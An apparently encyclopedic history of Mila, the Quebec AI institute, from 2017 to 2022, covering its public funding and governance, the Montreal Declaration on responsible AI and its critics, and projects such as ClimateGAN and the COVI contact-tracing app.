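# Mila, the Quebec AI institute, from 2017 to 2022

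## How a university laboratory became a Quebec-wide institute

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit research institute in Montreal. It grew out of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio ran at the Université de Montréal. Several Quebec universities have shared Mila since July 2017. They employ the professors, while Mila provides a building, computing power and support staff, and handles dealings with companies. In its early years, most of its money came from the Canadian and Quebec governments. Its mission, according to Mila's *Annual Report* for 2018-19, is to inspire the development of artificial intelligence (AI) "for the benefit of all".

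### Two laboratories and two governments

Bengio specialised in deep learning, a method that builds a program from many layers of simple computing units and adjusts the connections between them until the program's answers fit a large set of examples. Most systems that recognise images, translate text or hold a conversation now use it.

The second group came from McGill University, across the city. Its Reasoning and Learning Lab, which Joelle Pineau co-directed, was strong in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. This complemented the first group's speciality. Bengio wrote in the annual report that sharing premises let the teams work on "learning agents", programs that both perceive and act, and that such work required more careful thought about harmful consequences. Several years later, he turned his own research to AI safety.

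Federal money turned this collaboration into an institution. Hemmadi (2022), in *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, traces the funding to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had supported AI research since 1983, through decades when most researchers in the field thought neural networks were a dead end. Once neural networks worked, American companies began hiring their developers. University administrators and business executives lobbied Ottawa for a programme to keep them, and the March 2017 budget gave CIFAR $125 million over five years for a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. David McFarlane, then a policy director in the innovation ministry, told Hemmadi that the idea was easy to back and regional rivalry was the hard part. The strategy ended up with three institutes: Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Mila's share was $44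 million.

Much of the federal money paid for people. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair funds a professor's research, including students, and attaches the professor to one of the three institutes. CIFAR's *Nomination de 29 chercheurs à la première cohorte de titulaires d'une chaire* (2018) lists the first 29 holders, who shared about $30 million. Fourteen were at Mila, six of whom also held posts at Google, Facebook, DeepMind or Element AI, a start-up that Bengio had co-founded. Nationally, 15 of the 29 chairs were used to retain researchers already in Canada, and 14 went to new hires.

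Meanwhile, Quebec's 2017-18 budget promised $100 million over five years for an AI "cluster", and in May 2017 a steering committee began working out a strategy. Guy Breton, rector of the Université de Montréal, and Pierre Boivin, chief executive of the private investment company Claridge, chaired the committee. The universities incorporated Mila in July 2017, while the committee was still working. For some months the new body was little more than a legal entity. Its accounts to 31 March 2018 show revenue of $243,135, about nine-tenths of which it spent on administration.

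The committee submitted its report on 27 May 2018, and Dominique Anglade, the economy minister, unveiled it on 21 June as Quebec's AI strategy. Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, quote the committee's recommendation that the province pay Mila $65 million first and a further $15 million once it had met milestones to be agreed with the ministry. On 9 July Mila (2018) announced that the government would provide up to $80 million over five years. A rival party, the Coalition Avenir Québec, won the provincial election that October and kept the commitment. Its first budget set aside $32.5 million for Mila's growth.

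### The board and the chief executive

Under the mission set out in the July release, Mila was to train people in machine learning, pursue academic research, transfer technology to Quebec businesses, and support "socially responsible and beneficial development of AI". The last of these covered public dialogue and applications that benefit society. Mila's researchers contributed to the dialogue through the Montreal Declaration of 2018, a set of ethical principles, and the later AI for Humanity programme focused on the applications.

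A board of twelve, chaired by Boivin, oversaw the institute. Judging by the posts listed in the first annual report, six members were university administrators, from the Université de Montréal, McGill, Polytechnique Montréal and Université Laval. The other six came from business and finance. They included Michael Sabia, head of the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which invests Quebecers' pension money, and Alexandre Le Bouthillier, head of the medical AI company Imagia. An assistant deputy minister attended as an observer. Nobody on the list represented a civil-society organisation, although the institute's mission included a role in public debate.

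The board chose Valérie Pisano, a manager from outside AI, as chief executive. Mila (2018) announced her appointment on 3 May 2018, and she took up the post on 21 May. (Mila's annual report dates the hiring to June, and some later accounts wrongly say 2019.) Pisano had a master's degree in applied economics from HEC Montréal, the city's French-language business school, and had worked as a consultant at McKinsey. Since 2016 she had been chief talent officer of the Cirque du Soleil, responsible for its 3,500 employees and artists. She had also co-founded a project on women's leadership in business. The board asked her to secure the future of the research group and, with it, to develop Quebec's AI industry. Boivin said that Mila "must drive the rise of artificial intelligence and economic development in Quebec", and listed its work as training, research, technology transfer and social dialogue.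 Bengio stayed on as scientific director, and Pisano became responsible for the organisation.

### What the growth figures count

Mila grew quickly. The figures below are from its first *Annual Report*, for 2019-20, and its *Impact Report 2020-21* and *Impact Report 2021-22*.

| Date | Faculty | Researchers and students | Industry partners | Revenue, financial year to March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
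| Early 2018 | 9 | 140 students | fewer than 20 | $0.2 million (from July 2017) |
| March 2019 | 41 | 306, faculty included | 19 | $7.1 million |
| March 2020 | 64 | 593, faculty included | 42 | $17.0 million |
| 2021 | 87 | about 700 researchers, over 130 students | 84 | $22.9 million |
| 2022 | 101 | more than 1,000 | 105 | $31.1 million |

The faculty column counts both core and associate members. Core members are central to Mila's research, while associate members have looser ties and may work far away. Frank Wood, for example, held one of Mila's CIFAR chairs but taught at the University of British Columbia. Only 15 of the 41 professors were core academic members in March 2019, and only 23 of the 64 in March 2020. Two of the newer core members had moved up from associate status.

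The starting point is uncertain too. The annual report gives nine professors and 140 students for early 2018, but the July 2018 release gives 20 research professors and 220 student researchers. Mila does not explain the difference. The recruitment campaign had only just begun, so new hiring can hardly account for it, and the release probably used a wider definition. By the following March, the faculty had doubled if the starting figure was 20, or more than quadrupled if it was nine.

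The total of 593 for March 2020 has a similar problem. The categories of researcher that Mila lists for that date add up to 460, and the gap nearly matches the 130 students then taking professional master's degrees and diplomas. Without those students, the research community grew by about half in the year, while the headline total almost doubled.

Revenue, by contrast, understates the public money coming in. Mila records a grant as revenue only as it uses the money, and keeps the rest on its balance sheet until then. Colleret and Gingras put government payments to Mila in 2018-19 at about $14.5 million, twice that year's revenue. By March 2020 the institute held $54.5 million in cash, against yearly expenses of $17 million. A lack of cash was not what limited its spending on any one part of its mission at that point, though funders may well have restricted much of the money to particular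 uses.

The number of partners is a poor measure of how much companies paid. Sponsorships and research contracts brought in $458,000 in 2018-19, or 6 per cent of Mila's revenue. A year later they brought in $2.8 million, or 16 per cent, while grants still made up two-thirds of revenue. The number of CIFAR chairs at Mila grew along with the faculty, from 36 in March 2020 to 48 by October 2021, which was 44 per cent of all those in Canada.

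### Mile-Ex and the other universities

Until 2019 the members worked on separate campuses. In January of that year they moved into 90,000 square feet of the O Mile-Ex complex, in Mile-Ex, a Montreal neighbourhood where AI companies were already gathering. The first annual report describes about a dozen spaces set aside there for company laboratories. The first tenants were Samsung, Imagia, the analytics firm QuantumBlack, the public utility Hydro-Québec and the City of Montreal, and they began to arrive in late spring.

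Samsung's laboratory was closely tied to Mila because its head, Simon Lacoste-Julien, was also a Université de Montréal professor and Mila member with a CIFAR chair. He described its research as open science, meaning that others could read and use the results. Nine start-ups also took one-year places in a programme sponsored by the Caisse de dépôt. Tenants were close to researchers and possible recruits, and Mila earned $889,000 from leasing in 2019-20. Co-authorship figures show the effect on research. About 14 per cent of senior members' papers had an industry co-author in 2017-18, and about 30 per cent did the following year. For all Mila researchers, the share was 35 per cent in 2021-22.

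"Quebec-wide" somewhat overstates the breadth of Mila's membership. The Université de Montréal and McGill were the founding partners, and they worked closely with Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal. By March 2020 Mila also had professors from the Université de Sherbrooke and from Université Laval in Quebec City, which already had a seat on the board. Professors from the École de technologie supérieure, an engineering school in Montreal, had joined by 2021. Mila says it "hosts professors from" these three institutions, a weaker tie than the founders had.

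### Who steered the money

Colleret and Gingras are historians and sociologists of science at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), which was not one of Mila's partners. They argue that a handful of people both advised governments on AI and ran the organisations that received the money. They listed the 88 members of the main AI boards and advisory committees as of September 2019 and recorded who sat with whom. Bengio had links to 77 of them. The next most connected were Hélène Desmarais, a businesswoman, and Martha Crago, a McGill vice-principal, with 43 each. Boivin had 37. They estimate that organisations in which Bengio held a post controlled more than half of the public money for AI research infrastructure in Quebec, and that those Desmarais chaired or co-chaired controlled more than 40 per cent.

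These numbers measure who served together, but they don't show who made the decisions. Bengio was one of several directors of Scale AI, a consortium for AI in supply chains and the largest recipient with $290 million, so counting that whole sum as under his influence is a stretch. The make-up of the Quebec steering committee is better evidence of influence. Six of its members or observers had ties to Mila, more than to any other organisation, and the first of the committee's three priorities was Mila's growth. Colleret and Gingras conclude that everyone on the committee except the deputy ministers stood to benefit from its recommendations.

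IRIS, a Quebec institute for socio-economic research, had made a different complaint a year earlier. In *Financer l'intelligence artificielle, quelles retombées économiques et sociales pour le Québec ?*, Lomazzi, Lavoie-Moore and Gélinas (2019) argue that the spending would benefit a few specialised researchers and entrepreneurs and the big American technology companies, which could buy promising start-ups and patent the results. They also object that official advisers had picked the highest forecasts available. The accounting and consulting firm PwC, for example, had forecast that AI would add $15,000 billion to the world economy by 2030, about 400 times the AI industry revenue that another firm expected in 2025. That comparison is unfair, because a gain in world output is not the same quantity as an industry's sales. They were closer to the mark about start-ups. The American company ServiceNow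 bought Element AI in November 2020 for a fraction of its earlier valuation, after Quebec and the Caisse had announced about $132 million for it in 2019.

The two studies are not fully independent. The IRIS researchers were doctoral students at UQAM, and Colleret and Gingras credit two of them with initially prompting their own work. The later study also overstates Mila's public funding. It reaches $144 million by counting all $100 million of Quebec's cluster money as Mila's, but Lomazzi and colleagues report that the committee intended that sum for both Mila and IVADO, a neighbouring data-science institute. With up to $80 million from Quebec and $44 million from Ottawa, Mila's total would be at most $124 million.

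Boivin's case is the best test of the charge because the dates are on record. He became co-chair of the steering committee in May 2017. Colleret and Gingras write that he chaired Mila's board from July 2017, but according to Mila's annual report the board took shape in the spring of 2018. He was already listed as chairman in the release of 3 May 2018 about Pisano, and the committee did not submit its report until 27 May. For at least three weeks, and perhaps for ten months, he chaired the board of the institute that would receive the money while co-chairing the committee that recommended the funding. His company, Claridge, also part-owned the building across from Mila's new home into which Microsoft moved its Montreal laboratory in 2018.

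Colleret and Gingras say that none of this broke the law, and Boivin describes both of his roles openly in his message in the annual report. Mila would probably have received a large provincial grant under any chairman. Ottawa had chosen it as one of its three institutes before the Quebec committee existed, and the party that took power in October 2018 kept to the committee's plan even though it had not appointed the committee. But the criticism of how Quebec took advice still holds. Breton, the other chair, led one of Mila's founding universities, so neither chair was disinterested, and the province could easily have appointed one from outside.

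Defenders of the spending mostly answer IRIS's question about who gains from it, which business people had also raised. Louis Têtu, head of the Quebec City software company Coveo, complained to Hemmadi that "the head of AI at McGill is on the Facebook payroll", a reference to Pineau, who led Facebook's Montreal laboratory. Garth Gibson, chief executive of the Vector Institute, replied that Canadian companies, unlike foreign ones, had not known what to do with the research. Elissa Strome, who ran the federal strategy at CIFAR, pointed out that the researchers publish their work, so anyone can profit from it. However, a company with more computers and more data can profit from it faster. Mila's own figures are more relevant. In 2021 it reported that 90 per cent of the graduates of its professional programmes worked in Quebec organisations, and in 2022, 67 of its 105 partners were Canadian.

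The main economic reply is a PwC Canada study that Mila cites in its 2021-22 report. PwC estimated that public investment in AI raised Quebec's gross domestic product by $1.9 billion between 2017 and 2021. It also estimated that the $800 million the two governments spent supported an average of more than 3,000 well-paid jobs a year and generated more than $400 million in tax revenue, about half of the outlay. Mila does not say who commissioned the study, which matters because many organisations in the field depended on the same funds. Mila's summary also does not compare these results with the effect of spending $800 million in another field, or show how the gains were divided, so it leaves the objection from IRIS largely unanswered.

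Colleret and Gingras had predicted that the institutes would soon ask for more, and Mila did. *Un pôle mondial d’intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2021), Mila's brief to the provincial government, argued that more than 30 countries now had AI strategies, that Ottawa had just tripled its own investment, and that it was the provinces' turn. Quebec responded in May 2022 with more than $217 million for AI research and innovation over five years. Of this, $125 million was for areas that Mila calls key to its work, though Mila does not say how much it would receive.

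In June 2022 the federal government launched the second phase of its AI strategy, for which the 2021 budget had set aside up to $443.8 million over ten years. The first phase had focused on researchers, but the largest item in the second, $185 million, was for commercialisation. Another $162.2 million was for academic talent, $48 million for research programmes, $40 million for computing power and $8.6 million for technical standards for AI.

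## The Montreal Declaration of 2018

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, published on 4 December 2018, sets out ten ethical principles. It came out of a consultation in which the Université de Montréal, one of Mila's founding universities, asked the public how society should use AI. The university led the work with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funds, and CIFAR gave some support. Mila's own part was small. Its *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents the document as the work of the university and the research funds, and adds only that Mila supports it and invites all citizens to sign.

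Individual Mila researchers did more. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, started the project in 2017 and led it. He, Bengio and Pineau were on the nine-member committee that wrote the first draft. Of the other six members, three worked in philosophy or ethics, and the rest came from law, public health and the data-science institute IVADO.

### From seven values to ten principles

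The committee presented its draft at the close of a forum in Montreal on 2 and 3 November 2017. It had one sentence for each of seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable*, Université de Montréal's mid-term report of June 2018, explains that the organisers deliberately kept these sentences simple and uncontroversial. The public was to interpret and complete them in workshops, a method the organisers called co-construction.

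Between February and April 2018, the organizers held about 15 workshops, which more than 500 people attended. Some were "citizen cafés" in public libraries, and others lasted a full day. Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities* also lists a session at a museum in Quebec City and one inside an undergraduate course on ethics and domestic security. The participants were ordinary citizens, AI specialists and other experts, and people from unions, professional bodies, companies and politics.

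A session began with a talk on what AI is and which ethical questions it raises. Participants then split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator and a story set in 2025 about education, health, work, justice or the "smart city". Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes one story about Soline, an elderly woman who lives at home with a robot called Vigilo. The robot tracks her dementia, prepares her pills and talks with her, and her family can look up every exchange. The group wondered whether the robot relieved relatives and medical staff of their responsibility, and whether Soline wanted her family to know everything. Participants ended the session by proposing remedies. One group discussing health wanted research programmes to encourage open-source algorithms, which would cut costs and make the systems more transparent.

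The organisers defended their small groups with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group has a better than even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chances improve as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 68 per cent of the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. The organisers conceded that discussion destroys the members' independence, but argued that good information and moderation make each participant more competent, and that holding many sessions compensates for the small size of each group.

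This argument is looser than the theorem, which applies only to votes on a question with a correct answer. The workshops produced concerns and proposals, and the team counted how many tables had raised each one. The "strong democratic legitimacy" that the organisers wanted for their recommendations therefore depended mostly on who came and how freely they could speak. The attendance figure is a little uncertain. Dilhac later told members of Parliament about more than 20 events over eight months, including some in Paris and Brussels, but still gave the total attendance as more than 500, so either the later events added few people or nobody updated the number.

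The workshops changed the text. The draft had a single sentence on justice, which covered both social justice and discrimination by gender, age, disability, sexual orientation, origin or religion. Participants worried that systems would be biased and, separately, that AI would widen economic inequality. The June report suggested a principle for each concern, and the final text has one on equity and one on "diversity inclusion". But the drafters departed from the workshops' division by putting the ban on discriminatory systems under equity and giving most of the diversity principle to conformity of opinion, filter bubbles and monopolies.

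Two other new principles, on caution and the environment, also addressed concerns from the workshops. Participants had wanted a principle on transparency too, but the drafters placed its content under democratic participation. Most participants insisted that a human should make the final decision, and this became part of the principle of responsibility.

### Three principles in an emergency room

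The final text is Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Under its ten principles, AI systems should:

1. increase the well-being of all sentient beings;
2. respect people's autonomy;
3. protect privacy and intimacy;
4. preserve solidarity among people and generations;
5. remain open to democratic scrutiny and control;
6. contribute to a just and equitable society;
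7. leave room for social and cultural diversity;
8. come from developers who exercise caution;
9. leave responsibility for decisions with humans;
10. be environmentally sustainable.

The declaration has 62 numbered clauses under its principles. The principles have no order of priority, and readers must interpret them so that they do not conflict. Dilhac gave the members of Parliament the example of medical data, where privacy may count for less provided that using the data improves patients' health and each patient consents.

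A hypothetical case shows how much the declaration's clauses matter. A public hospital installs a program trained on past cases to rank emergency patients by urgency. The program places a woman with chest pain near the bottom of the list, and she has a heart attack in the waiting room.

Under the responsibility principle, a human must make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation. The human must decide freely and with the relevant information, "where time and circumstance permit". So a program may rank patients, but a nurse has to settle the order, and a nurse who approves every ranking without looking at the patients is not making an informed decision. The exception is harder to apply when a crowded night rules out individual review, because the clause has no test for whether it still holds if the hospital caused the crowding by cutting nursing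 posts. Humans must always make the decision to kill, with no such exception.

The Montreal Declaration states that only humans can be responsible for decisions that follow an AI system's recommendations. But under another clause, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on developers or users when a reliable system causes harm while in its intended use. If a program ranks 99 patients in 100 correctly but misranks the hundredth, a woman who then has a heart attack, perhaps nobody is to blame. That may well be fair, since doctors also make blameless mistakes. However, the declaration does not define "reliable" or provide for compensating her.

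Under the democratic participation principle, the woman should know if a program made the decision. The hospital must be able to give her the main factors behind it, in language she understands and in the form it would expect from a human. For example, a nurse might say that she was 34 and her heart trace was normal. The system's decisions must also be "intelligible to their creators", which is hard to achieve with deep learning because developers often cannot trace a ranking back to reasons. A strict reading of this clause would keep much of the technology in which Mila specialised out of hospitals and courts, while a looser one would require only a list of influential factors. The declaration does not specify which reading is correct. Under the same principle, citizens should also have the chance to deliberate on the aims and limits of public systems like this one, including whether age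 should affect a patient's rank.

The caution principle requires strict tests of reliability and security before a system goes on the market, and public authorities must have access to those tests. The declaration also requires public bodies to open the code of their decision-making algorithms to everyone, unless misuse would create a high risk of serious danger. Patients who studied the triage code, for example, might learn which symptoms to exaggerate. Under the caution principle, it is "prudent to restrict open access" when misuse endangers public health or safety and is also highly probable. A few patients jumping the queue would hardly endanger public health or safety, but hundreds might. The hospital has to estimate both the danger and the probability of misuse, and the declaration sets no threshold for either.

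Because the Declaration's only clause on when to hold back an algorithm requires both conditions, it excludes rare but very large harms. For example, a misuse with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, but the clause does not cover it. The general duties to anticipate harm and limit harmful uses still apply.

The Declaration has no clause on advanced systems that escape human control. The closest clause requires that people "at all times be able to verify" that AI systems are doing what they were programmed to do, and another reserves the decision to kill for humans. Neither clause deals with a system that resists correction, or requires that people be able to switch it off. The 2017 draft came slightly closer, because its sentence on autonomy also called for responsible control of the autonomy of computer systems, which the final principle omits.

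The organisers wrote in the June report that an AI able to reflect on moral ends would pose a far more important problem for humanity's future than the problems of the day. But they expected such reflection to remain a human activity in the short and medium term, and worked on that assumption. Bengio had similar concerns, writing in The Conversation in December 2018 about autonomous weapons, job losses, discrimination and privacy.

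### Signatures, policies and the 2022 review

Signing the Declaration is voluntary and creates no legal duty. Abitbol (2021) counted 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations that had signed by November 2021. Later versions of the Université de Montréal's list have 277 and then 306 organisations. The version with 277, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, includes the Quebec Liberal Party, the construction company Pomerleau and the University of Waterloo. It lists "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI" separately, though they are probably the same company. The signatures show that the principles appealed to many kinds of organisation, but not whether any of them changed its practices.

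Dilhac acknowledged this in his testimony to the House of Commons ethics committee, which is on openparliament.ca. He said the Declaration was meant to guide standards, regulation and legislation, and compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, a non-binding code for medical research. Bengio had also described the principles as a basis for new rules and laws. It is therefore fairest to judge the document by what governments and other institutions did with it.

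The Declaration had little effect in its first years. Raso, a legal scholar at McGill who has written the most detailed critique of it, notes that the office of Quebec's chief scientist promoted and relied on it. This is weak evidence of influence, since the chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, had spoken on behalf of the research funds at the launch. Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, treats the federal directive on automated decisions and the AI bill of 2022 as separate, state-led efforts, and does not identify a law that adopts the Declaration's text.

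The Declaration had more effect on research bodies. The day before the Declaration's launch, Quebec announced an International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies, which Quirion expected to build on the principles. The observatory, at Université Laval, published a grid in 2021 for examining the ethical issues of an AI system. In April 2023, the observatory, CIFAR and Algora Lab issued a guide to public deliberation. Dilhac directs Algora Lab, which is attached to the Université de Montréal and Mila.

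Earlier that year Marco Laverdière and Catherine Régis, a law professor who had worked on the Declaration, published a model code of ethics for health professionals who use AI. Université de Montréal's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* lists it among the project's news. Professional orders can discipline their members, so such a code could give the principles some force, but only if an order adopts it.

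In December 2022 the project published its own review, which lists the main activities that the Declaration had inspired in four years and sets priorities (Université de Montréal, 2022). The priorities were to increase the Declaration's influence and get its principles applied, so its authors still regarded application as unfinished. They had consulted one another, their partners and signatory organisations, which makes the review a poor guide to what outsiders thought. According to Université de Montréal's *Roundtable* (2023), they discussed practical application again in February 2023, with Mexican researchers who wanted to use the principles in the state of Jalisco. By then Régis was in charge of renewing the Declaration.

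The best evidence of how signatories applied the Declaration comes from a small study published in late 2023. Bretel (2023), in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and interviewed about ten. One company said that its engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist, who followed each project from design to market. This gives someone a clear duty but fits poorly with the Declaration, which requires everyone involved in development to exercise caution. Many organisations that had little to do with computing had signed because they read the Declaration as a general code of ethics. Bretel concluded that AI organisations were still working out their ethical and legal problems, and that the Declaration's concepts needed no updating, even for generative AI. The interviewees were probably among the more committed signatories,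 and Dilhac was one of the study's supervisors.

### Critics and the authors' replies

The most common complaint is the lack of enforcement. Raso points out that lawyers and engineers also have broad ethical principles, but that licensing, complaints procedures and penalties back them up. Responsible AI, by contrast, "makes broad commitments without 'teeth'". The authors reply, as Dilhac did in Parliament, that the principles come first and binding rules should follow. Participants at every workshop table asked for legal provisions, which supports his position, but the principles protect nobody until such provisions become law.

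Raso also finds the consultation opaque, arguing that the public record does not show who took part, what information they received or how far they could dissent. She overstates the gap, because the organisers' June report has charts of participants' sex, age, education and occupation, and refers to a list of names at the end. It also records dissent from participants who objected to treating social problems as technical ones, and from others who doubted that governments were able or willing to regulate a profitable technology. Her criticism of the choice of experts is stronger. She finds nobody among them from disability studies, race studies or science and technology studies. Bengio had written that "all forms of expertise were included", but the published list of the team does not support this. The breakdown of participants also does not make them representative, since people who give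 up an evening to discuss AI in a library are probably more interested in it than their neighbours.

The most serious criticism is that the exercise lent legitimacy to the AI industry. In *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020) argue that the Declaration defined in advance the problems it set out to solve, and so absorbed criticism instead of answering it. Raso adds that it treats harms as future risks when algorithms already do harm, and that it avoids the question of whether certain systems should exist at all. This last charge is too sweeping, because one clause forbids developing AI that imposes a way of life through oppressive surveillance. But the workshop stories do fit the criticism, since Vigilo was already in Soline's home when the discussion began and the obvious question was how to manage the robot. The draft preamble also said that people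 must ask whether such developments are "responsible and desirable" ("responsables et souhaitables" in the French original), but the final preamble omits this sentence.

The organisers had heard this objection during the consultation and replied to it in the Université de Montréal's June report. They accepted that past technologies gave people good reason for distrust, but argued that deploring AI would neither stop it nor change its course, whereas taking part might. Dilhac went further in Parliament, saying that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts. Companies did not write the Declaration's principles, though two members of the 14-person scientific team had industry ties, Pineau to Facebook and Bengio to Element AI.

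The reply still assumes that the technology is coming in any case, but in Quebec its arrival was partly a public decision. The university's rector had co-chaired the committee behind the province's AI strategy. The ten principles appeared five months after Quebec announced its grant to Mila, too late to be a condition of it.

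## AI for Humanity and its projects

Mila's mission was to support applications that benefit society and public debate about AI, among other aims. The institute gave this work to AI for Humanity, which grew from a small item in its accounts into a department that ran applied projects, taught researchers about ethics and advised governments.

### The department and its budget

Mila's first annual report, for 2018-19, lists seven managers, none of them in charge of AI for Humanity. The next report lists Benjamin Prud'homme as director of AI for Humanity. By 2022 he had been joined by Anna Jahn, who directed a new public policy and learning team, and Rose Landry, who led work on AI ethics.

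The department stayed small for some time. It explained in a project description published by Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds internships, that the pandemic had forced it to keep "a lean organizational structure". It wanted to build a database of court rulings on AI but could not hire anyone to do it, so it planned for a business student to lay the groundwork.

Mila's accounts show what it spent under this heading in its first two full years.

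| Expense | 2018-19 | 2019-20 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Humanity | $56,758 | $135,650 |
| Industry relationships and corporate laboratories | $1,028,578 | $2,142,850 |
| General administration | $1,416,438 | $2,543,629 |
| All expenses | $6,826,271 | $16,962,460 |
| AI for Humanity's share | 0.83% | 0.80% |

Spending on AI for Humanity more than doubled, but so did Mila's total expenses, and the department's share stayed at about 0.8 per cent. In 2019-20 Mila spent 16 times as much on its dealings with industry as on AI for Humanity.

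Mila does not define the line, but it probably leaves out most of the projects' cost. Universities pay the professors, and research grants and scholarships either appear under research or never pass through Mila's accounts. The figures are a better guide to the department, since $135,650 would have paid for perhaps two employees. They stop in March 2020, and the summaries in Mila's *Impact Report 2020-2021* and *Impact report 2021-2022* put projects, industry relationships and training under a single heading, so readers cannot tell whether the share rose as the department grew.

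### Pictures of a changed climate

In one of the earliest projects, Bengio's team tried to make climate change feel less distant. They planned a website and mobile application, then called ClimatePix, that would show people realistic pictures of its effects to encourage them to change their behaviour. By 2020 Sasha Luccioni, a postdoctoral researcher, was directing the work.

An image generator learns best from matching pairs of images, but few people have photographed the same street from the same spot before and during a flood. *ClimateGAN* (Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined real photographs with images from a virtual world, where the researchers could add water. One part of the system marks the area of a photograph that water would cover, and another paints the water. In side-by-side comparisons, people mostly preferred its flood images to those of other image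 generators.

Mila put the system online in October 2021 as *This Climate Does Not Exist*. A visitor enters an address and sees the street under a flood, a wildfire sky or smog. The pictures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since the system will flood a street on top of a hill. The comparisons also measured how the images looked, not whether they changed what viewers do, which was the project's aim. Mila's *Applied Projects* does not list the generator as a current project.

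### How COVI estimated the risk of infection

COVI, a contact-tracing app for Covid-19, was much larger and came much closer to affecting the whole country. Mila's annual report counts it as research, though Prud'homme helped write its design and defend it. *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute’s COVID-19 contact-tracing app* (Patriquin, 2020) reports that Mila assembled a team of 50 soon after social distancing began in March 2020. On 9 April, Bengio expected a first release in about a week, according to The Logic's *Montreal computer scientists expect to launch contact tracing app in less than a week*.

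Most contact-tracing apps gave a yes-or-no answer. Two phones that came close to each other recorded the meeting over Bluetooth, and if one owner later tested positive, the other received an alert. This method ignored symptoms, and the alerts often came too late, because people can pass on the virus before they feel ill.

*COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020) proposed an app that gave a graded estimate of the user's risk. The app asked for the user's age, sex, health conditions, symptoms and habits, such as wearing a mask. A program on the phone used these answers and the risk levels of the people the user had met in the past 14 days to estimate whether the user was infected and how contagious they had been on each day. It rounded each day's estimate to one of 16 levels.

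If Bob develops a fever on Thursday, his phone may calculate that he was probably contagious on Monday, when he had lunch with Alice. It then sends his new risk level for Monday to her phone, which recalculates her own risk and may advise her to stay at home, even though Bob has not had a test and Alice has no symptoms. Her phone shows her only advice, not a number, because the designers feared that people would react badly to one.

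The team trained this program with a simulator of the epidemic. Call everything that a phone can observe *X*, such as symptoms, test results and encounters, and everything hidden *Z*, such as whether the owner is infected and since when. The simulator, *P*, invents people with both. The predictor, *Q*, has to work backwards from *X* to *Z*, and it learned to do so from simulated towns of about 30,000 people, where the right answers were known. Once volunteers began sending real data, the team planned to adjust *P* and *Q* together by raising the right-hand side of this inequality:

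$$\log P(X) \;\ge\; E_{Q(Z|X)}\left[\log P(X,Z) - \log Q(Z|X)\right]$$

The left-hand side measures how likely the data recorded by phones are under the simulator. The two sides are equal only when the predictor's predictions about *Z* match those implied by the simulator. Raising the right-hand side therefore favours a simulator that fits the real epidemic and a predictor that is consistent with the simulator.

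COVI's privacy protections made the estimate harder because they hid whether two encounters were with the same person. If 1 person in 100 is contagious, someone who has 100 short encounters with one housemate has a 1 per cent chance of having met a contagious person, but someone who has them with 100 different people has a 63 per cent chance. The phone therefore had to infer which encounters were with the same person by grouping messages with similar risk levels and arrival times.

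Bengio and colleagues tested an early version of COVI on a simulated population of 1,000, of whom 60 per cent used the app. They compared it with general social distancing and with yes-or-no tracing, adjusting the rules so that people had the same number of contacts in each case. The virus spread most slowly with COVI. The result was encouraging, but the evidence was weak because the predictor had been trained on the same simulator used to test it. The test would not have revealed errors in how the simulator modelled the spread of the virus. *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing* (Bengio, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result, again in simulation.

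### COVI's privacy design

COVI kept users' answers about their health on their phones unless they agreed to share them for research. No central authority held a list of who had met whom. The team dropped GPS soon after it published *Livre Blanc COVI V1* (2020), the first French version of the design, and kept only the user's rough postal area. Phones would normally delete their records after 30 days, and the research server would delete its records after 90 days at most.

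A separate non-profit, COVI Canada, was to hold the shared data and could not sell it. Two former judges, Louise Arbour and Louise Otis, agreed to head it. The federal privacy commissioner told a parliamentary committee that his office had advised Mila on federal law at Mila's request (openparliament.ca, 2020).

The white paper describes an attack that no app of this kind can prevent. In its example, a hotel with 1,000 rooms wants to know which guests are infected and has ten phones running the app. At night it switches on a different combination of phones outside each door. Ten phones give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, enough for every room to have its own. If a guest later tests positive, the combination of phones that receive an alert identifies the room, and the register gives the name. COVI carried an additional risk because it also sent messages about people who had never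 tested positive. The team limited the messages to 16 levels so that many people would share each one.

Mila's public defence was less careful than the white paper. In Mila's *COVI*, Pisano and Bengio wrote that all the data collected was "anonymous". The white paper calls the shared records pseudonymised, meaning a code replaces the name. Such records can sometimes be traced to a person by combining them with other information.

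### The objections and Ottawa's decision

The fullest criticism came from Quebec's observatory on the societal impacts of AI. Langlois (2020), in *Analyse sur l’application de notification de contacts COVI et commentaires de l’équipe de Mila*, set out its researchers' objections alongside Bengio's replies. At least two of the contributors were themselves associate members of Mila. The contributors praised the team for assessing the effects on privacy even though the law did not require it.

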